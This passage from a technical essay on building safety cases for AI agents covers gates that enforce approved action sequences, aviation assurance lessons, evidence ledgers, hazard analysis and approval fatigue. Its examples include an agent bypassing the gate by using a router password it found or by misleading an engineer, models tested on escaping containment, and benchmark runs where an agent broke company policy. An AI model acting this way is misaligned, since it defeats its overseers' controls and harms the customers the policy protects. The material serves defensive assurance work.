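The main difficulty with the approach is that the guards engineers can assure may be too crude to be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and emergency braking would not deal with all of them. Guards also add complexity and can cause failures themselves. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice between exact checks and a judge model.

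Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of circumstances, with an assured detector to choose between them. The release agent could have one approved set for normal operation and another for outages. The developer would also need evidence that the agent can't trigger the outage set by reporting an outage that hasn't happened.

### Guidance on AI in aviation in 2026

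By September 2026, neither American nor European regulators had settled on a complete framework for certifying AI in aircraft. According to the magazine Airways, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of machine-learning systems can't rely on traditional aviation design assurance. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

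The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI on a scale from level 0, where it only processes information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it released a draft of its final planned concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to level 3 operations, where the human may be remote or absent. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific parts of aviation. The EU's AI Act leaves most of this work to aviation law (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*).

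One of EASA's principles resembles the argument for a gate. When an approved organisation uses an AI tool, the tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on the outputs without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors, so a developer whose gate passes difficult cases to a person will struggle to give that part of the safeguard a failure probability.

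### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. The aircraft already had a safety case, written mostly by BAE Systems for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

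He traced the failure largely to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, which should have challenged the work, did not do so properly. Several months of uneventful releases could encourage the same assumption about an agent, and a long log of correct refusals might make that assumption more convincing.

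Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would focus on what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the danger, and written by people who knew the aircraft rather than routinely outsourced to consultants. He also called for a stronger, independent airworthiness regulator, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. For the release agent, the engineers who run the website would write the case. They would list every way they know for unreviewed code to reach the public, including routes that bypass the gate, and name the person responsible for each one that remains open.

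## The safety argument from an enforced approved set

A safety case for the release agent has to use a fact about the gate to support a claim about the website. The claim so far has been that unreviewed code does not serve the public. That claim would hold even if the gate refused everything, or if it left a reviewed but faulty version live for a week. A reviewer would want the broader claim that running the agent behind this gate is acceptably safe for the website.

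### Five premises

The argument for the broader claim has five premises.

1. Soundness: every approved sequence, and every prefix of one, is acceptably safe in the stated conditions.
2. Enforcement: the gate executes an action only if it continues an approved sequence.
3. Complete mediation: every effect the agent can cause passes through the gate.
4. Matching conditions: the deployment matches the stated conditions.
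5. Safe refusal: wherever the gate might refuse an action, refusing it is acceptably safe.

For the release agent, the stated conditions might be that an entry in the release log means a competent person reviewed the code, and that the public version before each release had also passed review. Without the second condition, a rollback could restore unreviewed code.

The enforcement premise guarantees that the sequence executed so far, *s*, is always a prefix of an approved sequence. Complete mediation means that the agent has caused no effects other than those of *s*. Since the deployment matches the stated conditions, soundness applies, and those effects are acceptably safe. The gate can still contribute to harm by refusing an action the website needed, so the argument also requires safe refusal.

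If any one premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows:

| Premise that fails | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Soundness | For emergencies, someone approved "select *v*, route traffic to *v*, record review of *v*". The gate correctly executes it, and the public gets unreviewed code. |
| Enforcement | The gate checks that a review is on record but doesn't compare version numbers, so a review of 4.1 lets the agent release 4.2. |
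| Complete mediation | The agent finds a password for the traffic router in a configuration file and changes the routing directly. The gate never receives a request. |
| Matching conditions | The developer installs the gate on a second website whose current version never had a review. A rollback there returns users to unreviewed code. |
| Safe refusal | Version 4.2 passed review but is charging customers twice. The agent asks to roll back "4.2." with a stray period, the gate refuses, and the agent gives up. |

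The last case is also partly a failure of soundness. If the agent had crashed instead of mistyping the version, the faulty release would also have stayed live, so a strict reviewer could say that the prefix was never safe. Safe refusal adds a great deal if the developer has judged only the actions themselves, but if the developer has shown that the website stays safe however long a run pauses at each prefix, it adds little beyond covering how staff and other software react to a refusal.

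### The goal structure

Here is the argument as a short goal structure, with the evidence that each premise needs.

```
Goal: running the release agent behind this gate is acceptably safe
Context: this website, these four actions, this version of the gate
Strategy: consider what the agent does and what a refusal leaves undone
|
|-- Soundness
|     Evidence: a hazard analysis; a review of every path
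|     through the state machine
|
|-- Enforcement
|     Evidence: a proof, or tests of every action in every state;
|     a check that the tested code is the code in use
|
|-- Complete mediation
|     Evidence: a list of every account, password and network route
|     the agent can use; an outside team's attempts to change traffic
|     without the gate
|
|-- Matching conditions
|     Evidence: configuration records; checks of each stated
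|     condition during operation
|
|-- Safe refusal
      Evidence: an analysis of what happens if the run stops in each
      state; drills in which staff take over after a refusal
```

Tests and proofs of the gate's code support only the enforcement premise. This premise also has the best theoretical support, because staying within the prefixes of an approved set is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

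Aviation's record suggests that the other premises need more attention. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish showing that a system meets its safety requirements from showing that those requirements deal with every hazard. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in the first task, and that all trace back to the requirements. The 737 MAX's requirements, for example, didn't deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. For the release agent, a missed hazard would be a failure of soundness or of the stated conditions. Complete mediation has no close parallel in this record, because an autopilot doesn't look for ways around its monitor.

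### Two readings of soundness

"Every approved sequence is acceptably safe" can mean two things. The strict reading is that each sequence is safe whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it. The loose reading is that approved sequences are rarely harmful, given how the agent usually chooses.

Let *r*(*s*, *c*) be the probability of harm when the agent executes sequence *s* in conditions *c*, and let π(*s*, *c*) be the probability that a run consists of *s* in those conditions. The risk of a run is then

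Σ π(*s*, *c*) × *r*(*s*, *c*).

The model influences π. On the strict reading, *r*(*s*, *c*) is at most a small number ε for every approved sequence and prefix in every stated condition. The sum is a weighted average of numbers no larger than ε, so it can't exceed ε, whatever the weights. The developer therefore doesn't need to claim anything about how the model chooses, and this part of the argument still holds if the model changes.

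On the loose reading, the risk depends on the model's weights. Suppose 100 versions of the website's code have passed review, but version 3.7 is so old that it would corrupt today's customer records. The current model nearly always selects the newest version and picks 3.7 in only one run out of 100,000. A new model might prefer versions with a long history of stable operation and pick 3.7 in one run out of 20. The risk would rise by a factor of 5,000 with no change to the gate or the approved set. An attacker who can plant text in what the agent reads might raise it further.

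The agent may also choose when to act. Suppose a release is dangerous only during the busiest hour of the week. An agent that releases at random times would hit that hour in about 0.6% of runs, but another agent might choose it every time. The strict reading therefore requires a bound for each condition rather than an average over the week. A developer who meets only the loose reading can often meet the strict one by shrinking the approved set, in this example by excluding version 3.7 and any release during the busiest hour.

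The difference matters most to developers who use another company's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications do, and that the model may change without notice. A safety case that relied on how the old model chose actions would then be out of date before the developer knew.

Even on the strict reading, a new model can affect the rest of the case. The limit ε applies to each run, so a model that starts ten times as many runs can bring ten times the yearly risk. The claim of complete mediation also carries over to a new model only if the developer has shown that no other route exists. If the developer has shown only that the old model never found one, a more capable model may still find one.

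### Huang's assurance ledger

A developer will have evidence of very different strengths for the five premises, such as a proof for one and a few weeks of testing for another. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, a preprint of October 2026, proposes a ledger to keep track of it. Each entry is an obligation, which names a deployment, a rule, the situations in which the rule applies and the standard of evidence required. There are three standards:

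- exact: the rule holds in every run, under stated assumptions;
- suite: on a named set of test runs, the rule applied at least a given number of times and the agent never broke it;
- risk: the probability of a violation is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs.

An obligation is *established* if the evidence meets the required standard. It is *addressed but not established* if the developer has a method that could provide suitable evidence but has not met the standard, perhaps because a test found a violation or because nobody has run the test. It is *unaddressed* if none of the developer's methods could provide such evidence.

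Huang applied the ledger to 456 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of a telephone company. In these runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted each of 114 tasks four times. Huang added checking methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one method flagged.

| Method added | What it checks | Runs flagged so far |
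|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | whether the run ended with the required result | 231 |
| Rule checker | 19 rules from the company's policy, over the whole log | 391 |
| Support check | whether the agent's own readings justified selling extra data or saying that a fault was fixed | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | whether the run so far resembles runs that later failed | 407 |
| Gate | one rule, before the action takes effect | 407 |

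The rule checker made the largest difference because the benchmark mainly checks results. In one run, the agent read that the contract for a suspended line had ended. It got the overdue bill paid, restored the line against company policy, and handed the customer to a human. The benchmark gave this run full marks because only the handover was required. The agent broke the rule against restoring such lines in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

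In all, 160 runs passed the benchmark but broke at least one of the 19 rules. Even a very low benchmark failure rate would therefore be weak evidence that an agent rarely breaks the rules. Huang proves that, in general, a developer who wants to bound the probability of a violation has to add the probability of violations that the outcome test passes. Repeating the outcome test doesn't measure that probability.

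A safety case would overstate its evidence if it counted the early-warning monitor and the benchmark as independent, because Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts. The monitor raised an alarm in 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, compared with about 93 expected by chance, but in none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang doesn't count them as compliant, because they could contain failures that none of the methods checks for.

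### One exact result

The gate strengthened one claim without adding any runs. It lets the agent restore a line only if no earlier record in the run has shown that the contract ended. When Huang replayed the recorded runs through the gate, it rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. The ledger therefore has two entries for this rule. The rule is addressed but not established for the agent without the gate, which violated it 30 times, and exact for the agent with the gate, though Huang calls the second entry "conditionally established".

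The conditions correspond closely to the premises for the release agent. Every relevant call must go through the gate (complete mediation). As part of enforcement, the gate must also keep the history of the run and check the same state in which the action executes.

The ledger also lists what the gate does not establish. The rule concerns the recorded state of the contract, and no method in the study could check whether the record was up to date. Huang marks the rule about the contract's actual state as unaddressed. To rely on that rule, a developer would have to make accurate records a stated condition and find evidence that the records are accurate. The replay also stopped at each refusal, so it provides no evidence of what the agent would have done next, and safe refusal remains untested.

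Another run shows the problem with soundness. The agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of her 15 gigabytes, told her she had plenty left, and then sold her another gigabyte for two dollars. It had checked her usage, got the price and stayed below the limit on top-ups, so it broke none of the rules. A gate that approved the sequence "check usage, get price, sell data" would have allowed this sale.

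Seven other rules met the suite standard because they applied at least once and the agent never broke them. This is much weaker than the exact result. One of the seven limits the agent to a single tool call per message, and all 456 runs complied. Since the four attempts at a task are not independent, Huang bases the calculation on the 114 tasks. With 95% confidence, the rate of violations is then below

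1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%.

Treating all the runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too optimistic. Neither figure applies to deployment unless real customers resemble the simulated ones.

Under the ledger, a new model, prompt or set of tools counts as a new deployment, and evidence carries over only with an argument for why it still applies. The gate's result can carry over because the gate applies the same rule whichever model proposes the action, so the developer has to recheck only the conditions. The developer would need to rerun the suite.

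Huang's counts come from a single configuration, and the study's 20 policy rules are one audited interpretation of the policy. The support check and the monitor are simple stand-ins for published methods, several of which Huang helped develop. The counts are therefore more useful for showing how the ledger works than for measuring how good each method is.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The ledger records the state of the evidence, but a reviewer also needs a way to challenge the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 for this purpose. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in assurance. The method builds on Claims-Arguments-Evidence and restricts arguments to five kinds of step, such as decomposing a claim into parts or incorporating a piece of evidence.

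Each step should normally be deductive, so that the lower claims together guarantee the higher one. If this depends on a further condition, the author states the condition as a *side-claim*. For the release agent, the step from the five premises to the top claim has the side-claim that harm can come only from the agent's effects or from refusals. Stating this prompts the reviewer to look for other sources of harm, such as staff paying less attention to releases because they trust the gate.

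A *defeater* is a claim that states a doubt about part of the argument. For example, a reviewer might object that the agent could tell an engineer that version 4.2 had passed review, and the engineer might then publish it. This defeater challenges complete mediation, because the agent would have caused an effect with a message that the gate didn't check. The developer could answer it by sending the agent's messages through the gate, or by having the router reject unreviewed versions no matter who publishes them. Before the case is finished, the developer must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been answered.

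Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what evidence measures from the conclusion it is meant to support. Tests can show that the gate gave the right answer in every case tried, but concluding that it executes only approved actions requires a theory linking the two. For the release agent, the theory could be that the gate's answer depends only on its five states, the four actions, and whether the version number matches. That makes at most 40 cases, so the tests can cover them all. If the answer also depended on the time of day, the theory would be false and the same tests would be much weaker evidence.

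Finally, the method asks how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind, and whether it fits the opposite claim equally well. Suppose the gate's log contains 10,000 correct refusals. The log would look the same if the agent also had a route around the gate, so it provides almost no support for complete mediation. An outside team's failed search for such a route is better evidence. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a route exists, and the team would find an existing one 80% of the time, a failed search reduces that chance to

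(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

This is an improvement, but it falls far short of Bloomfield and Rushby's standard that arguments be *indefeasible*, meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. The enforcement premise might meet that standard for a gate with 40 cases. Soundness and complete mediation probably can't meet it for an agent with broad access, so the developer would have to list the remaining doubts as residual risks.

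### The debate over safety cases for AI

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases into discussions of frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions and on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues explained how a safety case relates to a company's safety framework, its general policy for managing risk. A case that shows the company followed its framework must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute all took up the idea of safety cases.

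In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work relies on the authority of safety cases without using enough of their methods. Their main objection is that many of the proposed cases begin only after development is over. The developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers instead rely on decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one part of their evidence.

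Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. They ask whether a model pursuing the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They criticise one published template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their own example is a basic sketch, not a case for a real system. It covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's goals) and help with weapons of mass destruction. The criticism applies somewhat less to Buhl and colleagues, who acknowledge that some industries begin a case before development and update it throughout the system's life.

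An argument from an approved set avoids part of this objection because the developer designs the restriction before the agent starts work. But the criticism of hazard analysis applies in full. Without a systematic search for hazards, "every approved sequence is safe" may only mean that nobody objected.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the York group, makes the case about the whole system instead. It combines an ethical argument, an argument about the surrounding system, and arguments about the AI models within it. A gate would belong to the argument about the surrounding system. The ethical argument would cover what the gate can't establish, such as whether those who bear the risk of a bad release have had a say in accepting it.

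Others doubt that the traditional form suits AI at all. Lee and colleagues argue that classical cases assume a fixed specification, known ways of failing and components that give the same output for the same input. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and often have no agreed right answer to test against. They may be able to argue only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A gate has a specification and behaves predictably, so it restores some of the classical assumptions, but only for the enforcement part of the argument. Greenblatt, a critic from the alignment research community whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

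AI companies began applying the idea to training in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

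The proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live monitor that can pause a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. This accountability gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it isn't the independent review that nuclear regulators expect. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a large improvement.

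The guidelines partly answer the York criticism because they bring the safety case into development, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, where an agent like the release agent works. In November, OpenAI described a broader process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. In a safety case, those attempts would be evidence about complete mediation, and they would be most convincing when the attacking models are at least as capable as the model being contained.

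## Soundness: whether approved sequences are safe

A gate that works perfectly will still execute a dangerous sequence if someone has approved it, so the developer also needs evidence for the approvals. This evidence must support two of the five premises, soundness and matching conditions. A developer can support an approval with hazard analysis, simulation, formal proof, past use or human review, but these methods differ greatly in what they establish.

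### Hazard analysis of each step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Leveson's insight was that most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, while older methods look for a broken component. STPA suits AI agents because an agent may do harm even when all its tools work correctly.

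Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (what gives commands to what), identify unsafe commands, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss. In the third step, they ask whether each command could cause a hazard if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon. For the release agent, the result might look like this:

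| Action | Not taken | Taken | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select *v* | a version with a known security flaw stays live | *v* is too old for today's customer records | programmers change *v* after the agent selects it | no hazard found |
| Record review of *v* | an urgent repair waits | the entry describes a review that nobody did | the entry predates the last change to the code | the review covers only some files |
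| Route traffic to *v* | users keep a faulty version | unreviewed code goes live | traffic arrives before the database is ready | half the servers run *v* and half run the old version |
| Roll back | a version that charges customers twice stays live | the old version can't read records that *v* wrote | the rollback follows thousands of wrong charges | only half the servers go back |

Each entry leads to a constraint. The approved set includes a rollback for recovering from a bad release, but the table shows that the rollback can itself do damage. The developer could respond by approving the routing only if the old version can read whatever *v* writes. The "not taken" column also covers most of the prefixes, because when a run stops early, the agent never takes the next action.

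*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its method is to list the people an agent affects and what each of them values, then turn the most serious possible losses into rules that software can enforce. One rule for a calendar agent requires it to email every attendee directly after each change to an event. A gate could block every other action until the agent has sent the emails, but it couldn't make the agent send them.

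A hazard analysis gives a reviewer the reason for each constraint. It doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, and it can't show that the analysts thought of every hazard.

### Simulation and formal proof

A simulation can show what a sequence does in conditions that would be expensive or dangerous to create. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to judge actions that language models propose for industrial plants. It profiles two plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, covering matters such as procedures, hazards and the model's authority. An action that fails any safety check is ineligible, however good the model's diagnosis was. For instance, a model might correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading.

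One check covers the action's physical consequences. The profile or the evaluator's settings fix the minimum period to check, so the model can't pass by choosing a period too short for the harm to appear. According to Misra and colleagues, a pass means only that one action met one version of one profile. Engineers still have to review the site and manage any changes to it. The release agent's developer could similarly replay recorded traffic on a private copy of the website. This might reveal a double charge, but it would miss a fault triggered only by an unusual record in the live database.

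A formal proof covers every path through a model, including paths that nobody would think to simulate. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length. Without their rules, the analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data by email. With the rules, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. The search did not cover longer runs, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules.

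A proof also depends on how well the model describes the world. Zhu and Wang explored 340 states and 419 transitions of their model, and assume that it soundly represents the relevant effects of each action. Their claims exclude physical consequences that the model leaves out. If the release agent's model represents routing only as a change in where requests go, no proof about that model will reveal that version 4.2 deletes old records when it first starts.

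### Past use

Suppose the release agent has followed the same approved sequence 300 times without harm. The calculation used for Huang's 114 tasks then gives 95% confidence that the probability of harm per release is below about 1%, but only if future releases are independent and resemble those 300.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general limit on judging an agent from its observed behaviour. If the agent's context holds *L* symbols, each with *B* + 1 possible values, then for every check that makes fewer than

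(*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1

calls to the agent, there are two agents, one safe and one unsafe, that receive the same verdict. With ten possible symbols and a context of only six, the limit is 1,000,005 calls. The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, which passes through every possible context exactly once before it repeats. An agent that follows such a sequence can behave well for a very long time before it reaches the context in which it does harm.

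This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such agents are. It also applies only to checks that treat the agent as a black box. A reviewer can examine each path in an approved set, which is a good reason to base a safety case on the set instead of on the agent's record.

The tools that carry out the actions can still be black boxes. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto et al., 2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. It behaved correctly for fifteen releases before someone added a line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker. The package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. An approved sequence ending in "send email" would have had an excellent record until that update, and a gate would have kept executing it afterwards.

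### Four ways an approved sequence can do harm

An approved sequence of actions can still cause harm through the arguments passed to those actions. In Doshi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the calendar agent to add an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. With the user's permission, the agent moves the meeting and emails the coworkers who were due to attend, but the email gives the treatment as the reason. The agent took the right actions in the right order, and no attacker was involved. The approved set failed because it allowed any text in the email. Doshi and colleagues suggest approving only emails that use a fixed template, or asking the user before private information goes out.

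A sequence that was safe when approved can become dangerous if the system it acts on changes. For example, if engineers reorganise the customer database after approving a rollback to version 4.1, the old version may be unable to read it. A gate that only compares actions with the approved set can't detect this problem, because the actions are the same. Zhu and Wang's history-aware checker missed 11 cases for related reasons, including expired authorisations that the recorded sequence didn't show.

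**Interleaving runs.** Two runs can be safe separately and harmful together. Suppose one run releases version 4.2, finds that it charges customers twice, and rolls back. A second run releases version 4.3, which fixes the fault. Consider this order:

1. The first run routes traffic to 4.2.
2. The second run routes traffic to 4.3.
3. The first run rolls back.

A rollback restores the previously live version, which is now 4.2. This brings back the faulty version and takes the repaired one offline, although both runs followed approved sequences. The first run's four actions and the second run's three can interleave in 35 orders, 10 of which end this way. The developer could prevent this by keeping one state machine for the whole website instead of one per run, or by requiring each rollback to name the version it restores. Zhu and Wang check the possible orders when an agent combines subtasks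 of one approved task, but they exclude combinations of separately approved tasks.

**Slow accumulation.** Lotfi and colleagues give two examples in which every step passes its own check but the steps add up to a failure. In the first, an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the part that serves public safety, until the network misses a mandatory recovery deadline. In the second, a clinical agent brings forward several hospital discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they violate an observation period that the care pathway sets for the patients as a whole. Neither example involves an attacker. Both are illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

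A gate can prevent changes from accumulating if it keeps a running total. Suppose each change may cut the public-safety capacity by at most 5%, and the agent makes 20 cuts of 2%. All 20 pass, but the remaining capacity is 0.98²⁰, or about 67% of the original. A minimum on the capacity itself would stop the agent earlier. For the hospital, the gate would need to keep a record of discharges from earlier runs, because an approved set that describes one patient's discharge contains no rule about other patients.

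### Approving an outcome

When someone approves an action, they usually have a particular result in mind. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that checks the result itself. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database contains a trigger, a rule that makes it do something extra whenever a record changes. When the agent runs the approved command, the database reports success, but the trigger has also inserted a notification that nobody approved.

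Let *A* be the collection of lasting changes that the application has approved, and *E* the collection that the action actually causes. EffectMatch classifies the result as

- exact if the record of *E* is complete and *E* = *A*;
- diverged if the record is complete and *E* ≠ *A*;
- indeterminate if the system can't establish that the record is complete.

The application must specify *A* before execution, without input from the agent. If the agent derived *A* from its own request, the comparison would only show that the agent did what it proposed.

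With a suitable database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a private transaction, so the changes aren't yet permanent. It collects every write, including those made by triggers, and compares them with *A*. If the writes match *A*, it makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it cancels them all and blocks any work that depends on them. In the example, the invoice stays pending and the notification disappears.

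Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks, for which they wrote the approved outcomes in advance. They ran each task three times without faults and three times with each of four faults. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a system that cancels the work when a tool reports an error.

| Fault | Wrong results saved: direct execution | Wrong results saved: cancel on error | Wrong results saved: EffectMatch |
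|---|---|---|---|
| A write is missing | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| A write happens twice | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| A value is wrong | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| An extra field changes | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

All three systems saved the correct result in all 36 fault-free runs. The final state was still correct in 27 of the runs with a repeated write. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the system that cancels on error rejected 12. A gate that enforces an exact sequence would also have refused the repetition, so an outcome check can be less restrictive as well as safer.

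In a larger test of 206 tasks, EffectMatch again kept every correct result and saved no incorrect ones, although the approved outcomes came from earlier successful runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, the rule-based system, on three database tasks. Its rule stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command, but none of the nine that a trigger added.

Better judgement before execution couldn't have caught those hidden writes. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that look identical in advance, one harmless and one with a hidden effect. An approver who sees only the request must give both cases in a pair the same answer, so if it approves *x* harmless cases, it can block at most 38 − *x* harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol approved both cases in eight pairs and withheld approval from both in the other 30. Comparing the actual outcomes distinguished the harmless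 case from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

The comparison needs a system that can hold changes back. If a remote service can't do this, EffectMatch reads the result afterwards and blocks dependent work, but the change remains. In tests on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered titles but reversed none. Zhang and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, and the database protection covers only a restricted configuration they registered in advance.

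Someone must still judge whether an approved outcome is safe. If the invoice is fraudulent, marking it as paid still matches *A* exactly. But a reviewer can judge a list of changes more easily than a command whose side effects depend on the database. For a release, the approved outcome could be "all servers run 4.2 and no customer record changes". If the developer can try the release on a copy first, comparing the result with this outcome would expose a version that deletes old records when it starts.

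### Human approval as evidence

Developers often ask a person to approve each action as it comes up. When an agent asks too often, people stop paying close attention, a problem that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The best measurements of it come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both are by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

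Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

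Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own code, but the decline during a session would still be a concern.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, which let them avoid approval requests for those commands. Most of these users' rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Such a rule defines an approved set but provides almost no evidence that the actions in it are safe.

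*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

People without a software background also approve actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. One group decided on every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. The table shows the share of approval requests that participants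 granted for five of the seven unrequested actions, and for all seven together.

| Unrequested action | Asked every time | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
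| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Not every approval was a mistake, because someone might welcome a call to the airport. But a third or more of the decisions allowed the assistant to delete a document permanently, which is harder to explain. The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. The last column covers only people whose rules led to a request, so the comparison with the other groups is less certain. The study was also a scripted simulation with no real accounts at stake.

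Reviewing finished work carefully is difficult too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28% of these faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

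A safety case that cites human approval should therefore state how often the reviewers catch unsafe sequences. Suppose one proposed sequence in ten is unsafe, and a reviewer approves every safe one but catches only 13.6% of the unsafe ones. The share of unsafe sequences among those approved is then

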